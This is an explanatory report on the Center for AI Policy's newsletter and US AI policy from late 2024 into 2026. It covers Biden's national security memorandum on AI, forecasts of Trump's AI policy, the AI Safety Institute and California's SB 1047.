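# The Center for AI Policy's AI Policy Weekly, October to December 2024

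## The newsletter and the organisation behind it

*AI Policy Weekly* was a free newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, published it from December 2023 until mid-2025, when the group ran out of money. The newsletter was written for people who work on AI policy for a living.

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, and a bipartisan House task force published its report on AI on December 17. These events mattered to CAIP because it wanted Congress to pass binding safety rules for the most powerful AI systems, and Congress had passed none.

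### What CAIP wanted

On its page *About this podcast*, CAIP called itself a nonpartisan research organisation working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It also lobbied extensively. By the spring of 2025 the group counted 406 meetings with congressional offices, and it never had more than ten full-time employees. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, worried most about biological weapons, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can follow, and people gradually losing control of their institutions to machines.

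CAIP's main proposal was model legislation, which it first published in April 2024 and revised a year later as the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act. Companies building the most advanced general-purpose models would have to submit to private audits. A small new federal office would hire people with enough technical skill to judge whether an audit was accurate and complete, and it could block a model's release if the audit was inadequate. The law would also set security requirements for AI hardware, change the rules on liability and give the government limited emergency powers. The 2024 version relied more on a government regulator, but CAIP gave private auditors a larger role in 2025 to make the idea easier for Republicans to accept.

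The proposal had critics from the start. Neil Chilson attacked it in the magazine *Reason*, and CAIP replied in July 2024 that the critique was "deeply misleading".

CAIP focused on Congress because the alternatives seemed easier to undo. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive order in a day, and Congress can override a state law, but Congress rarely repeals its own statutes. That reasoning is sound, but the strategy made CAIP's success depend on the slowest branch of government, and the Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed unusually few laws.

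### How the newsletter worked

Jakub Kraus wrote most of the newsletter. Kraus also hosted CAIP's podcast, and later wrote about AI for Lawfare before becoming an associate editor at the Center for AI Safety, according to Lawfare's page on *Jakub Kraus*. The newsletter was first called *3-Shot Learning*, presumably a pun on "few-shot learning", which means showing a model a few worked examples before asking it to do a task. The three shots were the three news stories in each regular issue, which closed with a quotation of the week. Issue #4 quoted a line Sam Altman wrote shortly after returning as head of OpenAI: "Incentives are superpowers; set them carefully." Kraus used it again to close the last regular issue because it fitted CAIP's view that AI companies need better incentives to avoid causing a catastrophe.

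That last issue, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, opened with the news that CAIP was closing for lack of funding. It has no printed date, but its latest item is the quarterly data-centre revenue of $39.1 billion that Nvidia announced on May 28, 2025, so the issue appeared in the last days of that month or very soon after. A weekly schedule that began in mid-December 2023 would reach number 77 at about the same time. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 78 *AI Policy Weekly* posts. The extra one came a month later and recommended another newsletter, *The Output*.

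People still disagree about why donors stopped funding CAIP. Green-Lowe blamed them for reading too much into one colleague's loss of interest, which was mostly for private reasons, and for having no formal criteria for grants. CAIP's own mistakes probably mattered too. It hired quickly, some employees were poorly suited to their jobs, and two members of the founding team left early.

A search for the issues from October to December 2024 found none, so this report lacks their dates and headlines. Only issue #77 was read in full, and only the opening headlines were available for #74 to #76. CAIP's views in late 2024 are therefore taken from statements and articles it published under its own name at the time, which may differ in tone from the newsletter.

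There are plenty of those. CAIP's catalogue of its own work, *AI safety policy solutions and thought leadership*, has 39 entries dated October to December 2024, and 21 of them are opinion pieces. No title among the 39 mentions the October memorandum. These are the entries closest to federal and state AI rules:

| Date (2024) | What CAIP published | Its position or subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Comment to the Commerce Department | Supports reporting rules for developers of advanced models; asks Congress to authorise them explicitly |
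| October 15 | Letter to the *Financial Times* | States cannot wait any longer to set AI safety rules |
| October 30 | Endorsements for Congress | Follows a survey of notable races |
| November 7 | Press release on the new Trump administration | Expects significant changes in AI policy |
| November 7 | Article on the AI Safety Institute | Asks Congress for money and formal authorisation |
| November 22 | Joint appeal with other groups | Twelve organisations ask Congress to pass bipartisan AI bills before the year ends |
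| December 3 | Article on evidence for regulation | Wants reports from AI developers now, while the science continues |
| December 5 | Statement on David Sacks | Looks forward to working with Trump's choice of AI adviser |
| December 17 | Statement on the House task force report | Praises the report; says more work is needed to write laws |
| December 20 | Statement on a bill led by Senator Mitt Romney | Welcomes a bipartisan measure on catastrophic AI risks |

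### The beliefs behind the selection

In the farewell issue, Kraus replaced the usual three stories with three beliefs that had informed CAIP's view of AI: AI was already powerful, spending on computer chips would make it stronger, and Congress had not finished preparing.

To show that AI was already powerful, Kraus listed more than thirty things that it could do by the spring of 2025. Some are serious, such as solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medallist, or holding text consultations with patients about as well as board-certified primary care doctors. Others are less serious, such as playing *Pokémon Red* or generating a picture of a gingerbread castle. The list gives no failure rates and doesn't distinguish controlled studies from company demonstrations, so it is weak evidence of how reliable these abilities were. But it shows rather well how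 quickly the range of abilities was widening, because most of them were less than three years old.

The argument about chips has a clearer mechanism. In 2012 researchers trained one of the world's best models on two chips, but by 2025 the leading models needed tens of thousands. More computing power lets a developer process more data, which improves the model directly. It also lets engineers run more experiments, some of which produce algorithms that make the next model cheaper to train. As evidence of the money involved, Kraus cited Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, which had grown almost twelvefold from $3.3 billion in a little over three years, and Microsoft's 20-year contract to buy power from a revived reactor at Three Mile Island. Kraus also cited a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres would use between 6.7% and 12% of US electricity by 2028.

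Some of the largest sums in the list were planned investments. OpenAI's Stargate project "intends" to invest $500 billion, and the European Union hoped to "mobilize" €200 billion. These announcements are evidence of what investors and governments expected from AI, but nobody had yet built the data centres.

Kraus first listed what Congress had passed since December 2023, which included defence programmes, easier permits for chip factories and nuclear plants, a law that might force the sale of TikTok, and the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent. None of these laws requires developers of advanced models to test them for dangerous capabilities. Kraus compared these with eight bills that CAIP had endorsed and Congress had not passed. They ranged from protection for whistleblowers at AI companies to the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have put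 the most advanced models under federal oversight to reduce biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The comparison is slightly unfair to Congress, since at least two of the eight, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the Chip Security Act, were only weeks old.

Issue #77 doesn't show whether these beliefs decided what went into the newsletter each week, because anyone who sorts eighteen months of news under three headings will find enough to fill them. The headlines that Reletter preserves from the preceding weeks are a better test, though a very small one. Issue #76 led with the Trump administration's moves on AI infrastructure, which fits the belief about chips. Issue #74 led with the administration's budget request, which loosely fits the belief about government preparation. Issue #75 led with a Copyright Office report on AI training, which fits none of the three.

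CAIP's other writing from late 2024 also ranged more widely. In October alone it published articles on AI companions, fake product reviews and online sports betting. CAIP's beliefs probably shaped how it interpreted the news more than which news it chose. In the subtitle of the sports betting article, it blamed AI for "emotional despair and financial ruin" among fans, and in the title of the one on fake reviews, it called them the first step towards an economy driven by AI. In both cases, CAIP treated a small consumer story as a reason to worry about AI more broadly.

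### An advocate's newsletter beside a digest

*policy.ai*, a monthly newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offered the same news with less argument. In November 2024, Alex Friedland, who writes it, covered the October memorandum and the election, and in December, the House report.

The difference shows in how CSET and CAIP covered one story. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model was improving less over its predecessor than earlier ones had, and people began to ask whether AI progress was hitting a wall. CSET summarized the report, added Bloomberg's account of similar trouble at Google and Anthropic, included denials from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, and suggested that new methods such as OpenAI's o1 reasoning model might make the dispute less relevant. In a November 20 opinion article,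 "Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI", CAIP argued that even slower progress would be fast enough to disrupt American society. On that view, CSET's question of whether the slowdown was real matters much less for policy.

CSET was also more willing to play down an alarming story. When Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Meta's Llama model, CSET quoted a congressman who wanted a "critical reassessment" of how America protects its technology. It then quoted its own analyst Kyle Miller, who said the Chinese team had built a simple question-and-answer bot.

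The same issue of *policy.ai* also promoted its publisher, CSET, by advertising a job there, publicising its reports and listing 19 press mentions of its staff and research. But it did not tell Congress how to vote, whereas Kraus ended the legislation section of issue #77 by urging Congress to pass the endorsed bills "without delay". Issue #77 was a farewell, so it probably argued more openly than an ordinary issue, and the surviving headlines from #74 to #76 read like plain news. It is safest to use an advocate's newsletter to learn which bills exist and what their supporters hope for, and to look elsewhere for the case against them.

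### The rules in place by autumn 2024

Federal AI policy was based mainly on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. According to CSET, the order required developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to the government, gave federal agencies a long list of tasks, and started a pilot programme to share computing resources with researchers. It also led to rules for the government's own use of AI. CSET noted that agencies had until December 1, 2024, to adopt minimum safeguards for systems that affect people's safety or rights. The law firm Akin (2024) reported that the White House announced around the order's first anniversary that agencies had carried out their directives.

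The weak point was legal authority. CAIP liked the reporting rules that the Commerce Department proposed under the order, but in its October 8 comment it asked Congress to write them into law. It had made a related argument in June, after the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In a statement on its *Press Release* page, CAIP said that a future AI regulator would need powers that Congress had expressly delegated.

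The AI Safety Institute had a worse version of the same problem. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and it tested advanced models for dangerous capabilities before their developers released them. Developers could decline the tests, and the institute had no power to stop a release if the results were bad. In November 2024 CAIP wrote about the institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under a headline about biological risks and broken guardrails.

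No statute guaranteed that the institute would survive. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, had a bill to make it permanent. On October 21, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter November 1 2024*, a coalition of technology companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed, as did Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group. Companies rarely lobby for the office that examines their products, but this arrangement suited them because the tests were voluntary and, as they argued in the letter, a properly funded institute would help the United States write the world's rules for AI. CAIP also wanted the institute made permanent, as a step towards something with more force. In 2025 the institute reportedly had mass layoffs, and the government then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and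 Innovation, as Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*.

California had made the strongest attempt at binding rules. Its bill SB 1047 would have imposed strict safety standards on large AI systems and let the state's attorney general sue if they caused serious harm, according to Makaryan's *Policy Highlights, Week of September 30, 2024* (2024). The legislature passed it with overwhelming support, according to *The Neural Network* (2024) by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September. Makaryan wrote that Newsom objected that the bill was not based on evidence about AI risks, but accepted that California might still need to act on its own.

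CAIP had organised a letter urging Newsom to sign, and on September 30 it condemned his veto. The demand for evidence was harder to dismiss than the veto, because no catastrophe had happened yet. CAIP responded in a December 3 article, conceding that the science was unfinished but arguing that this was a reason to start collecting reports from AI developers, who hold much of the evidence.

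## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

On October 24, 2024, less than a month after Newsom's veto, President Biden issued AI rules that did not need legislative approval. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, gave orders to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments. Biden's AI executive order had called for such a document a year earlier. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, introduced it at the National Defense University as the country's "first-ever strategy" for using AI in national security and managing its risks, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. It was by far the fullest statement of US policy on the subject up to then, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the Washington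 think tank CSIS.

Biden set three objectives: the United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; its agencies should use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and it should work with allies on international rules for the technology. Behind all three was a worry that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it was slow to work with private companies, which had built the most capable models and held much of the computing power and talent.

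Much of the document is therefore about speed. Biden made it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI workers into the country, and told White House staff to simplify permits for AI infrastructure and the power lines that supply it. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to form a working group to recommend faster ways to buy AI, with procedures simple enough for companies without an experienced contracting team.

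### Testing and theft

Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that develop frontier models, which are general-purpose systems near the cutting edge. The institute would lead voluntary tests before and after release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The Energy Department took charge of nuclear risks, where testers may need secret data about weapons. Any agency that ran or funded safety tests had to send the institute the results within 30 days.

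Most of these orders had deadlines, which the White House counted in days from the signing:

| Deadline | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days (February 21, 2025) | National Security Agency | Develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks |
| 120 days (February 21, 2025) | Energy Department | Seek to develop rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 180 days (April 22, 2025) | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release; publish guidance for developers; develop or recommend benchmarks |
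| 180 days (April 22, 2025) | Energy Department | Finish a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| 210 days (May 22, 2025) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats |
| 270 days (July 21, 2025) | AI Safety Institute and Energy Department | Report findings to the president, then again every year |

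Biden left office on January 20, 2025, before any of these dates. The next president would decide whether anyone did the work.

The tests also depended on the companies, because the institute had to seek access to two models "subject to private sector cooperation". If it found that a model could seriously harm the public, it would send its findings and recommendations to the developer. Biden probably couldn't have authorized it to delay a release without a new law. The quota of two models was modest, since CAIP was already writing about the institute's evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by November 20. The lack of new funds in the memorandum was a more practical limit. CAIP had complained in September that the United States was committing far less to AI safety than its peers were.

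The White House considered it almost certain that foreign states wanted to take American AI advances and use them for their own security goals, and it listed research partnerships, investment schemes, insiders and hacking as their methods. Intelligence officials had 90 days to review whether they were giving this threat enough attention, and 180 days to list the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign government could most plausibly disrupt. Biden also told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would reveal how to train powerful models.

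The main thing to protect was a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying the great expense of training it. The Center for AI Safety, a separate organisation from CAIP, began its account of the memorandum in *AI Safety Newsletter #43* with American leadership and the theft of AI technology.

### Rules for the government's own AI

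The AI Safety Institute had no authority over AI used by the military and intelligence agencies. Biden left those agencies to oversee their own systems under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), released the same day as the memorandum. Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* divides the regulated uses into three categories: prohibited, high-impact, and those that affect federal employees.

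Agencies faced nine prohibitions. They could not, for example, use AI to work out someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing of the system and oversight of the estimate by trained people. Some bans were narrow. An agency could not track people "based solely on" their use of constitutional rights such as free speech, so an official with one additional reason might escape the ban. Others, such as the ban on unlawfully suppressing speech, covered conduct that was already illegal.

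The best-known prohibition barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to the information that reaches the president. But the rule allows AI to help at every stage as long as a person stays involved, and a person with four minutes to decide may simply accept a recommendation that the AI presents as certain. The White House was aware of this problem, called automation bias, and required agencies to train people to guard against it in high-impact uses.

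High-impact uses were legal but came with conditions. The category covered AI that served as a principal basis for a decision with serious risks to safety, rights or national security. Examples included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. Before such a use, an agency had to:

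- write down the purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and abandon the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks;
- test it in realistic conditions;
- where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it;
- train its operators and make particular people accountable for its decisions.

Breaking Defense (2024) pointed out that these duties also applied to AI already in use. Agencies also had to consider whether AI suited the job better than an older tool. Autonomous weapons were a large exception and stayed under an existing Pentagon directive, 3000.09.

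Each agency's Chief AI Officer could also waive any of the required practices for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to consult civil liberties staff or other officials, justify the waiver in writing and report it to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. But the same officer was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and removing barriers to its use, which gave the officer a reason to see a slow safety test as a barrier.

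The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to this arrangement because it let national security agencies police themselves. The framework included privacy officers, protections for whistleblowers and an annual public count of waivers, but all of these checks were inside the executive branch, and the White House stated that nobody could use the framework to sue the government. The ACLU was right on this point, since a person whom an AI system wrongly labelled a threat could complain to the agency but could not use the framework to take the case to court.

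Dean Ball, a policy analyst sceptical of much AI regulation, had nearly the opposite fear, that the wider body of Biden's rules for government AI would slow adoption. Both fears could have come true if ordinary systems went through months of paperwork while agencies sought waivers for the systems they considered critical to their operations, which are often the ones where a mistake does most harm.

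### Safety and the race with China

None of CAIP's titles from that quarter mentions the memorandum, but the group wrote about the same problem. On October 29 it published a research paper, *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race*, which examined the claim that safety and American primacy are "direct trade-offs". The *CAIP work* page also lists a November 18 Tech Policy Press op-ed on safety testing and competition with China, which gives CAIP's conclusion in its title, *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*.

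CAIP had set out two reasons in articles that August. The first was that an American lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, so protecting AI companies from hackers serves both safety and competition. The second was that even if the United States fixed its "porous firewalls", it could not win an arms race with AI that it had not aligned. Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend.

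The White House shared CAIP's concern about theft from AI companies. CAIP wanted the companies to report how their security practices compared with a set of standard measures. In the memorandum, Biden offered companies help against foreign spies but added no reporting requirements beyond those already in the executive order.

CAIP's argument is strong for security and control, where safety work directly protects the lead. It is weaker when safety means waiting. If a test delays a release by a month, a competitor who skips the test gains that month. Whether this matters depends on how long the tests take and how far ahead the country is. CAIP also noted in October that many voters preferred careful development to a strategy built on speed and geopolitical competition. That preference is a good reason for politicians to listen, but it isn't evidence about who would win the race.

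Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours faster adoption of technology, thought the memorandum showed that the administration took seriously the threat of losing the AI race to other countries. He hoped it would remind policymakers what was at stake (Castro, 2024). CAIP could have accepted nearly all of that, but the two organisations disagreed over whether binding safety rules would help the United States stay ahead or hold it back. The memorandum avoided this dispute by keeping the tests voluntary.

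The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called the memorandum progress in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), but urged the government to replace voluntary commitments with "compulsory requirements for safe AI". It also warned that a lack of cooperation would make international rules harder to achieve, and asked the government to carry out the memorandum whoever won the coming election.

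On November 16, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework already contained this rule for the United States. Xi's agreement was new, but the two presidents signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance.

CAIP responded on November 21 with an article on present and future military uses of AI more broadly. In its title, CAIP called the two leaders' statement "just the tip of the iceberg". It had already published a report in July arguing that autonomous weapons had arrived and needed guardrails. The comparison seems fair. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reported in *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) that existing efforts on AI and nuclear weapons had mostly dealt with human control over the decision to use the weapons. No dedicated framework existed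 for the other risks of putting AI into nuclear systems.

### What Trump replaced

The memorandum's critics and supporters disagreed about whether voluntary tests and internal rules could restrain agencies and companies when the memorandum also directed them to move faster. The White House had a reasonable case that they could. Officers are unlikely to rely on a system they don't trust, so testing can make adoption easier. But that case depends on having a president who wants the tests, because no law required them.

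Trump left the memorandum formally in place for more than sixteen months. Then, on June 5, 2026, he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The last phrase almost certainly covers the framework, although Trump did not name it. The two documents compare as follows:

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
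|---|---|---|
| Companies' models before release | The AI Safety Institute leads voluntary tests | No equivalent task, and no mention of the institute |
| Theft of AI technology | Intelligence reviews and closer scrutiny of foreign investment | Partnerships with companies on threat intelligence, staff vetting and security research |
| Agencies' own AI | Public lists of prohibited and high-impact uses | A new governance policy due in 90 days; bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
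| Nuclear weapons | A human must stay in the loop | No mention |
| Autonomous weapons | The existing Pentagon directive applies | The Pentagon must update the directive within 90 days |
| International rules for AI | One of three main objectives | No such objective; a strategy with allies against threats from foreign AI |

Trump's new orders kept some of Biden's aims. Like Biden, he wanted agencies to hire technical staff, obtain more computing power and buy from several suppliers. He kept the concern about theft and added a newer form of it, "malicious distillation", in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. He also told agencies to develop standard methods for testing their own systems and to prioritize research on keeping AI reliable and controllable.

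For that reason the title of EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is slightly too sweeping. EPIC, a privacy group, also dismissed Trump's references to constitutional rights and privacy law as "lip service". That criticism is stronger, because Trump replaced a public list of specific bans, including the nuclear rule, with a general duty to obey the law. Removing the nuclear rule does not authorise a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and Trump promised a new governance policy and a classified annex that could restore it. But the rule no longer appears in the president's main instructions on military AI, where the public could cite it.

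Trump's strictest new measures concern suppliers. Contracts must ensure that no company can switch off or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the new policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) singled out this power and warned that the coming change to the autonomous-weapons directive might radically alter how America uses AI in war. Waivers are still available, but they now let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, whereas in 2024 they excused it from a safety practice.

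Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) summarized the change as a move from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". That makes Biden's memorandum sound more cautious than it was, since much of it concerned faster purchasing. Still, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed adoption, a complaint close to Ball's in 2024.

Later events support the Future of Life Institute and CAIP on the important point that rules a president makes alone last only as long as a president wants them. They are much weaker evidence of whether Biden's rules worked while in force. The annual count of waivers would be better evidence, because a high number would support the ACLU and a low one would suggest that agencies were mostly following the required practices.

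Voluntary testing continued after the memorandum, but in a narrower form. Three days before he replaced the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Biden's list of dangers included cyberattacks, but also biological and chemical weapons and models that act on their own.

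## The November election and forecasts of Trump's AI policy

When Donald Trump won the presidential election on November 5, 2024, people working on AI policy knew little about his plans. His clearest promise was to get rid of Biden's AI executive order. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he had said he would "cancel" the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. GZERO Media's *Will Donald Trump let AI companies run wild?* reported these remarks and found the censorship pledge unclear.

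The Republican platform was hardly more detailed. It promised to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* (2024). In the order's place, Republicans would support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024) of November 21. Neither promise specified whether companies would have to test their models.

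In September, CAIP had complained about both parties' silence on AI. In *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI* (2024), it noted that AI came up only once in the debate between Trump and Kamala Harris, when Harris named it as an industry in which the United States should stay ahead of China. For its *Stoplight Report*, CAIP then reviewed the websites of both presidential campaigns and of Senate candidates in competitive states and open seats. By CAIP's count, only 4 of the 30 sites had any clear position on AI policy.

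CAIP found this strange because 86% of voters in one poll thought it likely that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. But voters' answers to a question about AI don't show that the issue would change their votes, and campaigns mostly talk about issues that change votes.

### CAIP's forecast

CAIP published its forecast two days after the election in a press release called *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). It expected Trump to "radically scale back" the executive branch's work on best practices for the AI industry and focus instead on American competitiveness.

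CAIP assumed that Trump would repeal Biden's order. Depending on what replaced it, the repeal could disrupt or even end the AI Safety Institute's pre-deployment testing, and companies' voluntary promises could become the main form of AI governance. CAIP admitted that the order had room for improvement but feared a "careless or hasty repeal".

It also expected states and foreign governments to regulate faster because Washington would be doing less. Companies would then face a patchwork of rules, which might cost them more in total than a single federal law. In September, CAIP had called AI too big an issue for a patchwork of state initiatives, but by mid-October it was also arguing that states could no longer wait.

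On national security, CAIP expected the administration to focus on competing with China and to give military AI more money and attention. It also expected the administration to cut the paperwork for starting new projects and steer funds to those that seemed most useful for American dominance. CAIP couldn't tell whether Trump wanted a "Manhattan Project" for AI, a government crash programme like the one that built the atomic bomb.

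The forecast ended with Trump's allies in the technology industry. The investor Marc Andreessen wanted minimal regulation, and Peter Thiel put competition with China ahead of safety. JD Vance, the vice president-elect, supported open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and worried that large companies would shape regulation to suit themselves.

CAIP called Elon Musk an "important exception." He had endorsed California's SB 1047 and thought the government should regulate AI like other products that might endanger the public. CAIP also mentioned his enthusiasm for cutting federal spending, but it didn't ask what would happen if the cuts reached the AI Safety Institute.

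### CAIP's welcome for Trump's advisers

On December 5 Trump named the investor David Sacks "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar". Trump (2024) wrote in *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump* that Sacks would focus on making America "the clear global leader in both areas". In CAIP's response the same day, Green-Lowe called Sacks "experienced and thoughtful", with "the expertise and the curiosity" for the job, and said that CAIP was excited to see what he could do.

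Axios' *Trump picks David Sacks as his AI guy* (2024) was less positive. According to the article, the conservative-libertarian wing of the technology industry had complained for years that Washington stifled innovation, and now it would get to "call the shots". This sounds much more like CAIP's own forecast from four weeks earlier, which cited the influence of venture capitalists as a reason to expect little regulation.

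Trump picked Michael Kratsios to run the White House science and technology office and Sriram Krishnan to advise it on AI. Kratsios had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration. Krishnan had invested in start-ups and worked at Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook. On December 23, CAIP wrote in the *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024) that the appointments signalled a "commitment to an even-handed approach to AI policy".

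When CAIP called the two men "even-handed," it was predicting how they would act as well as complimenting them, and the only evidence it offered was their careers. As a small advocacy group hoping to get meetings with new officials, it had every reason to be polite. Within two months, it was describing the administration's reported plans for the AI Safety Institute as a threat to the country.

### What others expected

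R Street, a centre-right think tank in Washington, forecast many of the same events and welcomed most of them. It criticised the Biden administration's "regulatory excesses" and expected Trump to replace the executive order while keeping some parts, such as its cybersecurity guidelines and encouragement of AI in government services.

R Street looked at Trump's first term, which was better evidence than the campaign had supplied. In 2019 Trump had signed an order promoting AI research and the use of AI in government. In November 2020 the White House budget office had told agencies to avoid rules that "needlessly hamper" AI, and to consider voluntary standards and pilot programmes instead. R Street also predicted that AI's demand for electricity would become an argument for looser energy and environmental rules, and that conservatives would campaign against "woke AI". It disliked that prospect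 because it thought the campaign would drag AI into the culture wars.

R Street disliked a patchwork of state laws as much as CAIP did. CAIP wanted to fix the problem with a demanding federal law, while R Street wanted a national framework modelled on the light rules that the federal government wrote for the internet in the 1990s. R Street left open whether Republicans would override state AI laws or defer to "states' rights", a question that CAIP's press release didn't raise.

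Others thought Trump's AI policy would depend on which advisers he listened to. On November 8, Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, described the outcome as "all very uncertain" because some of Trump's advisers opposed AI regulation while others, especially Musk, thought governments needed to act. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, asked AI safety advocates who considered the election result a disaster to keep an open mind.

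In *What Donald Trump's Victory Means for AI Policy, Chips, and AI Development*, Friedland of CSET saw a somewhat different split, between "accelerationists" and Republicans who distrusted large technology companies. The accelerationists included Andreessen, who said the victory "felt like a boot off the throat". The second group included Vance, who had praised the antitrust regulator Lina Khan. Friedland also cited Deb Raji of Mozilla, who shared CAIP's view that executive action is easy to undo.

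Transformer and CSET predicted that the winning advisers would decide policy. That forecast is hard to get wrong, but they were right to be cautious, because even well-informed gossip was unreliable. Politico's favourites for commerce secretary, the official who would oversee the AI Safety Institute, were Robert Lighthizer, Linda McMahon and Bill Hagerty. Transformer repeated the list, but Trump chose Howard Lutnick.

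### Would repeal end the institute's tests?

CAIP's fear for the AI Safety Institute was its most specific prediction, and that prediction depended on the institute's relationship to Biden's order. Many people thought the order had created the institute. Goldman (2024), in *Think Donald Trump's AI policy plans are predictable?*, wrote that the order had directed the Commerce Department to set it up. She quoted Adam Aft, a technology lawyer, who considered the institute one of the parts of the order most likely to be eliminated.

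Transformer had made a similar claim, then corrected it on November 8 after several readers pointed out that the order doesn't mention the institute. Biden had told NIST to work on safety standards and ways of evaluating models. The institute, an office the Commerce Department created within NIST, did this work. A repeal would therefore cancel the assignment without abolishing the institute, and Trump could give it much the same assignment again. Transformer still expected a repeal to have "a pretty big impact" on the institute's work.

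On the same day as its forecast, CAIP published an opinion article, *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, which explained that an administrative change inside an agency had created the institute. "Simple department-level action" could therefore shrink or abolish it, whatever happened to the order. CAIP had complained about the institute's funding in September, and it now added that the institute had only $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year.

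The article gives the better account of the danger. The tests took place under the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and repealing the order would not cancel those agreements. Biden's October memorandum was also separate from the order and outlasted it.

The Hill reported that Trump rescinded the executive order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, but the institute survived. Fortune (2025) made the same distinction as Transformer's readers, then reported that the real threat was the administration's plan to imminently fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted probationary staff, mostly people in their first year or two in a job, and a new office like the institute has many of them.

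In its response of February 19, 2025, CAIP argued that the government had only just begun serious work on AI safety, so most of its experts on catastrophic risk had recently arrived from private companies. Firing them, CAIP said, would save a trivial amount of money and leave the government unable to notice when an AI model could help with nuclear or biological weapons. CAIP then appealed to the one ally it had expected to favour regulation, Musk, who ran DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. It reminded him that he had just bid $97 billion for OpenAI in the name of safety, and asked DOGE to keep the experts.

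The administration's tone had changed as well. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), Vance said at a summit in Paris that month that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", and the institute's employees were not invited. By June the government had renamed the institute CAISI, but it was still operating in early 2026. It announced an initiative on standards for AI agents at that time, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).

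Transformer was right about the law. CAIP was right that the institute was in danger but wrong in its press release about the cause. The statute CAIP proposed in its opinion article would have made the institute much harder to abolish or redirect, but it might not have stopped the layoffs.

### The forecasts against events

| Forecast in late 2024 | Who made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
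| Trump repeals Biden's order | Nearly everyone | He did so on his first day | Right, but easy |
| Repeal could disrupt or end the institute's tests | CAIP | The institute outlasted the repeal; staff cuts were the bigger threat | Wrong cause |
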